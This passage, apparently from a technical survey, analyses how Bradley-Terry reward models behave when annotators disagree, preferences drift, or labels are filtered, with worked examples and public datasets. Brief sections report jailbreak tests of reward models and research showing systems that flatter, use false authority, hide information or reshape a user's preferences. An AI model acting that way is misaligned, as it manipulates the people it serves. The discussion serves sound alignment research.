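The sign reverses because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large differences. Raising the first group's difference from 2 to 5 adds 0.9 to the average but raises the group's probability of choosing $a$ only from 0.88 to 0.99. Symmetric disagreement distorts the estimate less. If reward differences follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the estimate converges to about 0.61, which has the right sign but is smaller than the mean.

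### What single labels cannot reveal

No other estimator can recover the average from such data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this with two populations that produce identical labels. In one, everyone's reward for $b$ is higher by 0.69. In the other, half the people prefer $b$ by 6.91 and the other half prefer $a$ by 0.69. In both populations, a random person chooses $a$ with probability $1/3$. The average differences in favor of $b$ are 0.69 and 3.11, but any estimator must return the same answer for both. Strengthening the preference of the half that favors $b$, and slightly adjusting the other half's, can make the gap between the averages arbitrarily large. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that in general even the order of the average rewards cannot be recovered.

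Repeated labels from the same person would help distinguish the two populations. If each person judged the pair twice, independently, their two answers would agree 56% of the time in the first population and 78% in the second. In this example, the correlation between one annotator's labels is the only evidence that annotators differ.

Comparing more responses can also help. A *mixture* of Bradley-Terry models assumes a few groups of people, each with its own rewards and share of the population. With two groups and $N$ responses there are $2(N-1)+1$ unknowns, while single labels give $N(N-1)/2$ preference probabilities. Four responses give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9, so at least five responses are necessary. Even then, the unknowns may not be recoverable, and Fang and colleagues describe these mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyze.

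### The fitted rewards as a vote count

When annotators with different preferences compare three or more responses, their combined preference probabilities may not fit any single reward function. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate then converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to those probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it.

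When annotators compare all pairs equally often and each response has its own free reward, the fitted model at this limit reproduces each response's average win rate, though not its win rate against any particular opponent. This follows from the likelihood equations given earlier. A higher fitted reward means a higher fitted win rate, so the model ranks responses by average win rate. This is the Borda count, which in elections awards points for every candidate a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking also holds with a ridge penalty, and Procaccia and colleagues derived the corresponding equations.

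The Borda count can disagree with both the average reward and the majority. In the following example, 60% of people belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and everyone always chooses the response they value more.

| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% | 0.31 |
| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 0.62 |
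| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | −0.93 |

In every pair, the majority chooses the response with the higher average reward. The fit still ranks $b$ first, because everyone prefers it to $c$. It predicts that $b$ beats $a$ 58% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when the majority agrees with the average reward in every pair.

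They also explain why strong preferences lose weight. If people choose without noise, a response's Borda count is the share of responses that each person likes less, averaged over people. Someone who finds a response slightly better than the rest therefore counts as much as someone who finds it far better. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority a little and may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

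### Near-duplicate responses

The limit depends on how often annotators compare each pair, so it can change when the set of responses changes, even if nobody's preferences do. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population of three groups in which $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 45% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit puts $a$ ahead of $b$ by 0.12. Adding an exact copy of $c$ to the dataset puts $b$ ahead of $a$ by 0.10, because $b$ does better than $a$ against $c$, and $c$ now counts twice as an opponent. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the copy would not change the limit.

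Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They then multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses. In a two-dimensional example with responses at three corners of a square, the response at $(1,1)$ has weight 0.375. Adding a near-copy at $(0.9,1)$ gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a copy close enough to the original changes the fitted rewards as little as desired, provided that similar responses have similar rewards for every annotator and that the dataset reflects the true preference probabilities.

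They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-copies, the topic with the highest average reward switched from romance to art under the standard fit, while the weighted fit hardly changed. The experiment uses a single prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

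The weights only replace one weighting of opponents with another, so they don't solve the problem of disagreement. The new weighting treats all regions of the embedding space as equally important, including regions where no chatbot would produce a response.

### The case for the pooled estimate

The pooled estimate is still a reasonable summary of many people's preferences. With two responses, it gives the higher reward to the one that most people choose. With more responses and balanced comparisons, it gives the highest reward to the one most likely to be preferred to a random alternative. The bounds on excess logistic loss for i.i.d. rows do not assume that the model is correct, so they apply to this estimate.

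The fit also ranks responses by average reward under a condition that Siththaranjan and colleagues identify. A residual is the gap between a person's reward for a response and the population average. The condition is that residuals are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, with some unusual distributions excluded. Differences between such residuals are symmetric around zero. The opening example violates the condition because its deviations from the average of $+0.8$ are asymmetric, at $+4.2$ for 30% of people and $-1.8$ for the rest.

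Limiting the weight of strong preferences can also help. If the 30% had a reward difference of 500 instead of 5, the average difference would rise from 0.8 to 149, while the probability of choosing $a$ would rise only from 0.486 to 0.488. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The average reward is not an obviously better target either. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person's reward difference is the log-odds of their choice, so it measures how consistently they choose. Someone with a difference of 5 picks $a$ 99.3% of the time, perhaps because the question is easy for them rather than because they care about it. Averaging these rewards gives extra weight to consistent people. But this is no reason to discount the loss to low-income students in the Pell Grant example, which is large by any sensible measure.

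Annotators can also gain from misreporting their preferences under Borda voting. In the table above, group 1 wants $a$ to win. If its members claimed to prefer $c$ to $b$, the average win rate of $b$ would fall from 70% to 40%, and $a$ would come first. Paid annotators have little reason to lie like this, but users who know that their feedback trains the chatbot might do so.

### Modelling the disagreement

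Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A response that divides people gets a large $s$, which pulls its predicted win rates towards 50%.

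They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The combined training data did not record which standard each annotator had used. The method estimated that the responses explained 53% of the variation in reward in the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method had detected the different standards.

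The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Two distributional models did slightly worse, at 30% and 32%, when they scored each response by its mean estimated reward. Scoring by the 1st percentile of the estimated distribution instead reduced these rates to 20% and 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by at most two percentage points. The improvement came from penalizing responses whose rewards were uncertain.

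The method still has the identification problem, because doubling every $\mu$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only relative values have meaning. The formula also treats the rewards of $a$ and $b$ as independent draws, although the same person judges both. With one label per person, a large $s$ may mean that people disagree with each other or that each person is unsure.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict the share of a population that would prefer one response to another, instead of assigning rewards. Each predicted probability $p$ is scored against a single label $y$ by $1-(p-y)^2$. The expected score is highest when $p$ is the true share, so one label per pair is enough in principle, and the method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. On Gemma-2-9B, 50,000 prompts with one label each gave a mean squared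 error of 0.076, while 5,000 prompts with ten labels each gave 0.097. This fits the theory that new prompts help more than repeated labels, but the two runs also used different training methods, and the labels came from another language model playing random personas. In the opening example, a perfect model of this kind would output 48.6%, which doesn't show that 30% of people feel strongly.

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study labels from ordinary chatbot users, some of whom click at random. If a fraction $p$ of the population prefers the first response, they assume that user $j$ chooses it with probability

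$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\big(p-\tfrac12\big),$$

where the attentiveness $\eta_j$ lies between 0 and 1. Even when $p$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, inattention distorts the estimated rewards unevenly. With an average attentiveness of 0.8, a true difference of 1 appears as 0.78 and a difference of 3 as 1.83.

To measure attentiveness, Cai and Li generate the two responses with two models of unequal quality and record how often each user picks the better model. This rate alone does not determine $\eta_j$, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time may be fully attentive if the population's rate is also 60%, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 if the population's rate is 100%. Their main theorem therefore assumes that the population's rate is known and is the same for all users' prompts. The estimates of the attentiveness distribution are then consistent as the number of users and the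 number of labels per user both grow.

Identifying inattentive users takes many labels from each user. Suppose attentive users pick the better model 70% of the time and inattentive users, who click at random, pick it 50% of the time. If the developer keeps users who pick it at least 60% of the time, then with 20 labels each, 25% of the inattentive users pass and 11% of the attentive users fail. With 100 labels each, these rates fall to about 3% and 1%. The filter also removes attentive users who prefer the weaker model's style, because the formula can only represent them as careless.

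### One parameter for each annotator

Giving every annotator a separate parameter may seem safest. Suppose annotator $t$ has a taste for length $\tau_t$, and the reward of the longer response in pair $i$ minus that of the shorter one is $\Delta_i$, which is the same for every annotator. Annotator $t$ then chooses the longer response with probability $\sigma(\tau_t+\Delta_i)$.

This is the *Rasch model*, which psychologists use for exams, with $\tau_t$ as a student's ability and $-\Delta_i$ as a question's difficulty. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) treats it as a Bradley-Terry model in which students compete against questions, so the graph links students only to questions. The paper adapts Han and colleagues' proof for sparse graphs to this case.

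Maximum likelihood over all the parameters fails when each annotator gives only a few labels. Take two pairs, and let every annotator label both. Annotators who choose the longer response both times get an estimate of $+\infty$, and those who choose the shorter one both times get $-\infty$. Neither group affects the estimates of $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. For the remaining annotators, the likelihood equation is

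$$\sigma(\hat\tau_t+\hat\Delta_1)+\sigma(\hat\tau_t+\hat\Delta_2)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\hat\tau_t=-\frac{\hat\Delta_1+\hat\Delta_2}{2}.$$

The fitted probability that such an annotator chose the longer response in the first pair is therefore $\sigma\big((\hat\Delta_1-\hat\Delta_2)/2\big)$. The true probability, given that the annotator chose the longer response exactly once, is $\sigma(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)$. Matching the two gives

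$$\hat\Delta_1-\hat\Delta_2\;\to\;2(\Delta_1-\Delta_2).$$

With two labels per annotator, maximum likelihood estimates a true difference of 1 as 2, even with a million annotators and independent labels. This is the Neyman–Scott problem again. With $m$ labels per annotator, the estimate is too large by a factor of roughly $m/(m-1)$, which is an 11% overestimate for ten labels. The error vanishes only if $m$ also grows.

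The calculation also suggests a repair. Among annotators who give different answers on two pairs, the odds of choosing the longer response in the first pair are

$$\frac{e^{\tau_t+\Delta_1}}{e^{\tau_t+\Delta_2}}=e^{\Delta_1-\Delta_2}.$$

The annotator's taste cancels, leaving a Bradley-Terry comparison between the two pairs. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) uses this fact to build an estimator that randomly matches each annotator's labels two at a time, keeps the matches in which the answers differ, and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to them. Each label enters at most one match, so the comparisons are independent. An older method uses every possible match, but according to the paper, the dependence between matches has prevented a satisfactory finite-sample guarantee. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general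 comparison graphs* (2026) applies rank centrality to the same random matches, using a theorem that allows the numbers of comparisons to be unequal and dependent.

This approach discards data. If annotators choose the longer response half the time, ten labels form five matches, and on average only 2.5 of them can be used. Some information also cannot be recovered, because adding a constant to every $\Delta_i$ and subtracting it from every $\tau_t$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore learn from the labels that one long response beats its rival by more than another does, but not whether long responses are better in general or merely appeal to these annotators.

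The cancellation also requires an annotator's taste to have the same effect on every pair. More plausibly, the effect grows with the difference in length, in which case the method works only if it matches pairs with equal length differences. Another approach is to assume that tastes follow a normal distribution and estimate its mean and variance, which replaces thousands of parameters with two. This is consistent even with few labels per annotator, if tastes are in fact normally distributed and the labels are varied enough to identify the distribution.

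### Preferences that drift

Preferences can also change while a developer is collecting labels. If the reward difference between $a$ and $b$ changes from $+1$ to $-1$ halfway through, each label favors $a$ with probability 0.73 in the first half and 0.27 in the second. The labels are then not identically distributed, even if they are independent. The pooled estimate converges to 0. With 10,000 labels, the 95% interval runs from $-0.04$ to $0.04$ and excludes both true values.

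If the developer recorded the date of each label, it can use only recent ones. A shorter window excludes more outdated preferences but leaves fewer labels. Suppose the difference drifts steadily by 1 over a year, starting near zero, and 10,000 labels arrive at a constant rate. An estimate of today's value from the last fraction $h$ of the year has a bias of about $h/2$ and a standard error of about $0.02/\sqrt h$. The best window is about 34 days, which gives a typical error of 0.08, four times what it would be without drift. Halving that error would take eight times as many labels, because the error falls like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of labels $n$.

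The same exponent appears in theorems for many items. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, average the win counts over time, giving more weight to results near the date of interest, and then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They assume that win probabilities are *Lipschitz*, meaning that they never change faster than some fixed rate. They also assume that every pair meets at fairly even intervals. With $k$ comparisons per pair and a bounded range of rewards, the largest error over all $N$ items is of order

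$$\Big(\frac{\log N}{Nk}\Big)^{1/3},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\Big(\frac{\log N}{Nk}\Big)^{1/2}$$

for fixed rewards. With 100 items and 100 comparisons per pair, these are 0.077 and 0.021. The guarantee itself needs far more data. Setting the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified to 1, it requires about 2.5 million comparisons per pair for 100 equally good items.

Averaging over time also makes finite estimates more likely to exist. Ford's condition has to hold only for the averaged data, so an item that lost every comparison this month can still get a finite reward because of an earlier win. The theorem of Bong and colleagues doesn't require the model to be correct. If the win probabilities at some date fit no reward function, the target is the closest Bradley-Terry model with all pairs weighted equally. The estimate then converges to that target only if the observed comparisons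 are also balanced, because uneven comparisons weight some pairs more than others.

Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, apply rank centrality to win rates averaged over a window. Their data arrive at $T+1$ evenly spaced dates, each with its own random comparison graph. The graph for a single date may be disconnected, as long as the graphs in a window together connect all the items. The error is of order $T^{-1/3}$ under the same Lipschitz condition, even with one comparison per selected pair at each date. An abrupt switch, like the one from $+1$ to $-1$, violates this condition. Any window that spans the switch mixes the two values, but the estimates recover once the window has moved past it.

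These results assume that labels are independent given their dates. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) makes the same assumption and also assumes that comparison times are spread uniformly over the period. Independence matters here because dependent labels can look like drift. If one annotator who likes long answers does most of the labelling in March, the estimated reward of long answers rises in March and falls in April. Choosing the window by how well it predicts held-out labels, as Bong and colleagues do, would then favor short windows that fit the annotator's habits. A change in who does the labelling has a similar effect, even if no individual changes their mind.

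### When the chatbot changes the people who judge it

So far, we have assumed that preferences change independently of the chatbot, so there is a definite curve to estimate. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that can change what people want. In their model, a person's reward function depends on a state of mind that the system's actions may alter.

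A feedback loop can then confirm whatever a developer believes at the start. Suppose users who often see flattering answers come to prefer them by a reward difference of 1, and users who never see them prefer plain answers by the same amount. A developer who starts with a flattering chatbot correctly estimates $+1$ from its users' labels and keeps the flattery, while one who starts with a plain chatbot correctly estimates $-1$ and keeps it plain. Each estimate is consistent, the labels are independent, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. But the two estimates have no single true parameter to converge to, because each developer's chatbot helped create the preferences that the developer then measured. The martingale argument for adaptively chosen pairs does not apply here, because it requires a fixed reward function.

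Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, a recommender system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. By his original preferences, the first conspiracy recommendation is worth $-100$. Once it has changed him, he values each further one at $+100$. If the system maximizes his reward as he judges it at each step, influencing him yields more total reward from the third step on. If it maximizes his initial reward function instead, it leaves him alone, but it would keep a Bob who started as a conspiracy theorist in that state. Retraining the reward model may not help, because he would repeat his current preferences.

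They compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count and find problems with all of them. Standard training on human comparisons resembles judging by a person's final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it. It can therefore reward flattery, false authority or hiding information if these persuade the annotator. A stricter rule accepts only policies that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system, but in examples like Bob's the only policy it accepts is doing nothing. These are small constructed problems, so they show that bad incentives are possible but not how strong those incentives are in deployed chatbots. The risk seems greater when labels come from people who use the system regularly, as in Cai and Li, than when they come from annotators who see each conversation once.

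A developer could measure the chatbot's influence by randomly assigning some people to use it regularly and others not to use it, then comparing their labels. The developer would still have to decide whose preferences the reward model should learn. Using only labels from people who did not use the chatbot would remove the feedback loop in the flattery example, but it would also discard changes of mind that users have good reason to welcome, such as those a tutoring or therapy chatbot is meant to bring about.

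## What experiments and preference datasets show about the bounds

Testing an error bound directly requires the true rewards, which nobody knows for chatbot responses. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about quantities that anyone can measure or look up.

### Questions with known answers

Shah and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge which of two circles was bigger, which of two people in photographs was older, and which of two pairs of American cities was farther apart. Each experiment had 140 workers, each randomly assigned to one of five comparison graphs: complete, expander, grid, barbell or path. The researchers then fitted scores to the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time, using maximum likelihood under Thurstone's model, and measured the error against the correct answers.

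The complete graph generally gave the smallest error and the path the largest, as the theory predicts. Differences between workers are an unlikely explanation because workers were randomly assigned. But every fit used five workers, so the experiment doesn't test how fast the error falls with $n$. Each worker also answered all the questions in a task, so the labels came in five clusters and were probably not independent. The predicted $1/n$ rate for squared error appears only in the researchers' simulations, which used labels generated from the assumed model and therefore check the mathematics but not how people behave.

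The correct answers are also imperfect substitutes for true rewards. It is probably easier to tell a 20-year-old from a 30-year-old than a 60-year-old from a 70-year-old. If so, no score proportional to age fits the labels, and some error would remain however many workers took part. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that misspecification can make real results differ from their predictions.

In further experiments, the researchers compared pairwise judgements with numerical estimates. About half of the workers chose between two items, and the others gave a number for each item, which the researchers converted into comparisons. For circles, 6% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 17% of the converted ones. Direct comparisons were more accurate in all five tasks with correct answers, though by only two percentage points for counting spelling mistakes, and they took less time.

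For three of these tasks, the researchers also fitted scores to five workers' comparisons, after rescaling the correct answers so that the largest was 1 in absolute value. The mean squared error per item was 0.17 for city distances, 0.36 for spelling and 0.44 for the pitch of sounds. If the true scores were evenly spaced, assigning 0 to every item would give an error of about 0.36 to 0.41 for lists of the length they used. The fitted scores for sounds were therefore about as inaccurate as assigning 0 to every sound, although they put about 76% of pairs in the right order.

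### What public preference datasets record

*HelpSteer3-Preference* is an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons of chatbot responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that three to five people independently labelled each comparison on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". After filtering, three labels per comparison remain. More than 6,400 annotators took part, so they contributed about 19 of the remaining labels each on average.

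The filter keeps the three labels that agree most and discards the comparison if even these differ by more than two points. This violates the rule against selecting rows by their labels. Suppose, for simplicity, that five annotators each choose one of two responses by flipping a coin. At least three must agree, so the retained labels are always unanimous. If each annotator instead prefers $a$ with probability 0.7, the retained labels favor $a$ 84% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit then converges to a reward difference of 1.64, almost twice the true 0.85. The distortion on a six-point scale is probably smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

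The filter also inflates agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this high value partly to the filter, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

Annotators also worked for different vendors. Scale AI managed those who labelled general, science and coding prompts, and their labels cluster around clear preferences. The company Translated managed those who labelled prompts in other languages, and their labels cluster around near-ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators to answer differently, or that the prompts may have been easier. The data cannot separate these explanations, because each vendor handled different kinds of prompts. Clustering standard errors by vendor would not help either, since there are only two vendors.

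Meta's *Community Alignment* dataset has a different structure, with many conversations per annotator and more than 2,500 prompts for which at least ten people compared the same responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected its 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

Annotators chose the best of four responses, and analysts often split such choices into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of whether people prefer responses that agree with them, splits 3,144 choices into 9,432 pairs. As calculated earlier, a best-of-four choice is worth 1.5 pairwise comparisons when the responses are equally good, so the 9,432 pairs would be worth about 4,700 independent comparisons, even if every choice came from a different person.

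Zhang and colleagues also show that common ways of generating responses leave little data on some features. They tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and drew four responses from each model by random sampling. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained a response expressing traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses with diverse values together, the share rose to 60%. If only sets containing such a response help estimate the coefficient on traditional values, the second method needs about a quarter as many labels for the same precision.

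The four responses now depend on one another, so proofs that assume independent draws from one policy no longer apply, including the proof of Ackermann and colleagues' importance-weighting formula. Lemma 3.1 still applies because it conditions on the responses.

### Agreement is not the correlation that matters

*TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, finds that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled prompts, while language models acting as annotators agreed with each other on more than 90%. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that their labels are more accurate.

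The effective sample size depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the noise in two labels that one annotator gives to *different* pairs. The agreement figures above do not determine $\rho$, because two people can agree often simply because most pairs are easy, whether or not each has consistent habits. We therefore cannot calculate the effective size of these datasets from those figures. For HelpSteer3, with 19 labels per annotator, the roughly 121,000 retained labels would be equivalent to about 103,000 independent ones at $\rho=0.01$, 64,000 at $\rho=0.05$ and 26,000 at $\rho=0.2$. These estimates assume equal workloads and ignore the effect of the filter.

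An analyst could estimate $\rho$ for a feature such as length from a dataset with repeated labels and annotator identifiers:

1. Record every pair with the longer response first, and subtract from each label the average label that other people gave to the same pair.
2. Multiply the two remainders for each annotator and each two pairs that the annotator labelled, leaving out cases where the same other people labelled both pairs.
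3. Average these products and divide by the noise variance, which is half the rate at which two people disagree on the same pair.

The order needs to be fixed because random order would make positive and negative products cancel. *Community Alignment* has the overlap between annotators and the many conversations per person that this calculation needs. NVIDIA's description of HelpSteer3 lists up to three individual scores with reasons for each comparison, but no annotator identifier. Without one, analysts can measure disagreement on a pair but cannot follow a person from one pair to another.

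Many datasets lack repeated labels for the same comparison. For its experiments on disagreement, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to restrict one dataset to comparisons with at least two labels.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. We would expect this rate if each person picked their favorite with probability 0.8 on every pair, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. So a good deal of randomness can come from within individuals. The sample is small, though, and participants who remembered their first answers may have repeated them.

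Agreement was 74% for comparisons that participants had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". The paper therefore tests models only on the "much better" comparisons. This gives clearer labels but again selects comparisons by how participants answered them. The difference between the two rates is also only about 1.4 standard errors.

### Does a single reward function fit?

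Samples from a language model provide a cleaner test of the Bradley-Terry model than human labels, because repeated answers to the same prompt in separate conversations are independent by construction. Any failure to fit must then come from the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about preferences.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare every pair in four lists of 50 items. The models chose which city had more people, which isotope had a longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. Each pair was presented in four wordings and both orders, with repeated answers drawn from the models.

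The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which every model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise satisfies. Their test measures how much the observed choices violate this condition and compares the result with simulated data that satisfy it. It rejected a single noisy ordering for nearly all combinations of model and task. When the researchers held the wording and order of presentation fixed, it did so for every combination, so differences between prompts do not explain the violations.

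One preference cycle came from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent orderings. Their mixture of Bradley-Terry models predicts held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model does. For human answers to the car dilemmas, the fitted mixture had an effective number of 2.6 orderings. The multiple orderings may reflect differences between people, within people or both.

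The mixture does not explain all the violations. In 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the test found violations even though the fitted mixture has only one effective ordering, which cannot produce them. The researchers mention two other possible causes of cycles, comparisons along several dimensions and correlated noise, but do not fit models of either.

With many samples, a statistically significant violation can still be too small to matter for predictions. Cross-validation on held-out pairs is a better gauge of how much the violation affects them. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this check in its study of models' film preferences. The held-out data should consist of pairs absent from the training data, not just extra labels on pairs already there, because the Bradley-Terry model's main assumption is that reward differences add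 up from one pair to the next.

These experiments do not show how badly Bradley-Terry fails for human judgements of chatbot responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites older psychological research on intransitive human choices to support more flexible models, but measuring that failure for chatbot responses would still require a fit to a chatbot dataset.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of estimation error

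Developers usually report *test accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. The theorems instead bound the error in reward differences. Doubling every reward can make this error very large without changing accuracy. A reward model with no estimation error can also have low accuracy because the labels are noisy.

Agreement between annotators limits how high accuracy can go. Suppose two people label each pair independently, with the same win probability, and agree on a share $A$ of pairs. The highest possible accuracy against one such label is then between

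$$A\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For a pair with win probability $p$, let $u=|2p-1|$. The agreement rate is $(1+\mathbb E[u^2])/2$ and the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathbb E[u])/2$. Since $u$ lies between 0 and 1, $\mathbb E[u^2]\le\mathbb E[u]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[u^2]}$. With 80% agreement and no ties, the best possible accuracy is therefore between 80% and 89%.

Below this ceiling, accuracy also has a different slope from estimation error. A small error $e$ in a reward difference changes the predicted winner only if the true difference is smaller than $e$, and those are the pairs on which a wrong prediction costs least. If the true differences have density $f(0)$ at zero and the errors are independent of them, then for small errors

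$$\text{loss of accuracy}\approx\frac{f(0)}{4}\,\mathbb E[e^2].$$

The typical error in a well-specified linear model falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss of accuracy should fall like $1/n$. If the true reward differences are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, the maximum accuracy is about 73%. A typical error of 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, and an error of 0.25 lowers it by about 0.4. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels and raises accuracy by about 1.2 points. The standard error of accuracy on a test set of 2,000 independent comparisons is about 1 point.

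The rewards may therefore still be improving when the accuracy curve is flat. Accuracy may also approach its assumed ceiling more slowly than the $1/n$ rate without contradicting the theorem, because the reward model may be misspecified or the ceiling may be wrong. Researchers can estimate the slope only if they vary the number of labels while keeping the prompts, annotators, features and training method the same.

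Results from different datasets show little about the effect of sample size alone. Wang and colleagues' best reward models reach 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test for models that judge responses. They report an improvement of about 10 percentage points over the best earlier results. HelpSteer3 is more than four times as large as HelpSteer2, but it also has different prompts and annotators, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

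The experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier is closer to the theory because it measured squared error in the predicted probabilities. But its two runs differed in training method, so it does not give a clean slope either.

### Leaderboards and a handful of votes

Public leaderboards apply the Bradley-Terry model to a fixed list of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better response or a tie. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the site counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, then computes scores by maximizing the likelihood.

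Each vote thus enters the likelihood as two rows. Standard errors from the inverse Fisher information would be too small by a factor of up to 1.4, for the same reason as when the contractor entered each label several times. The site instead uses a *bootstrap*, which refits the model to many datasets drawn with replacement from the original and takes intervals from the spread of the estimates. It also bases its published ranks on the endpoints of these intervals.

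If the bootstrap draws whole votes, the two rows from each vote stay together and the duplication does no harm. But this still treats several votes by one user as independent. Drawing whole users would account for the dependence between their votes, if the site can recognize returning users. Cai and Li point out that chatbot platforms can't require users to repeat a judgement, which makes careless voters harder to detect.

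Huang and colleagues ask how few votes they can delete and still change the ranking. They estimate each vote's influence on the difference between two chatbots' scores, delete the most influential votes and refit the model. Refitting confirms every change they report, but the search can miss small sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

In the table, the last column divides the number of deleted votes by the square root of the total.

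| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Deleted to change first place | Share | Deleted ÷ √total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 0.04 |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 0.05 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 0.16 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 0.18 |
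| ATP tennis | None | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 0.36 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 1.6 |

If voters compare two equally good chatbots $n$ times, the difference between their numbers of wins has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. Deleting one of the leader's wins reduces its lead by one, so deleting about $\sqrt n$ of them erases a lead of one standard error. That is 1% of 10,000 votes but only 0.1% of a million.

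When there are many chatbots, only some votes involve the top two, so the last column understates their lead as measured in standard errors. Still, a lead that disappears when two of 57,477 votes are deleted is far smaller than one standard error. The top two chatbots were effectively tied, and random variation could have put either first.

Percentages also make small datasets look more stable. The 2.2% for the tennis ranking, for example, is only six matches. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, is the most stable in both columns. Huang and colleagues suggest that its questions and annotators may explain this. It also ranks only six chatbots, so the gap between first and second may be larger.

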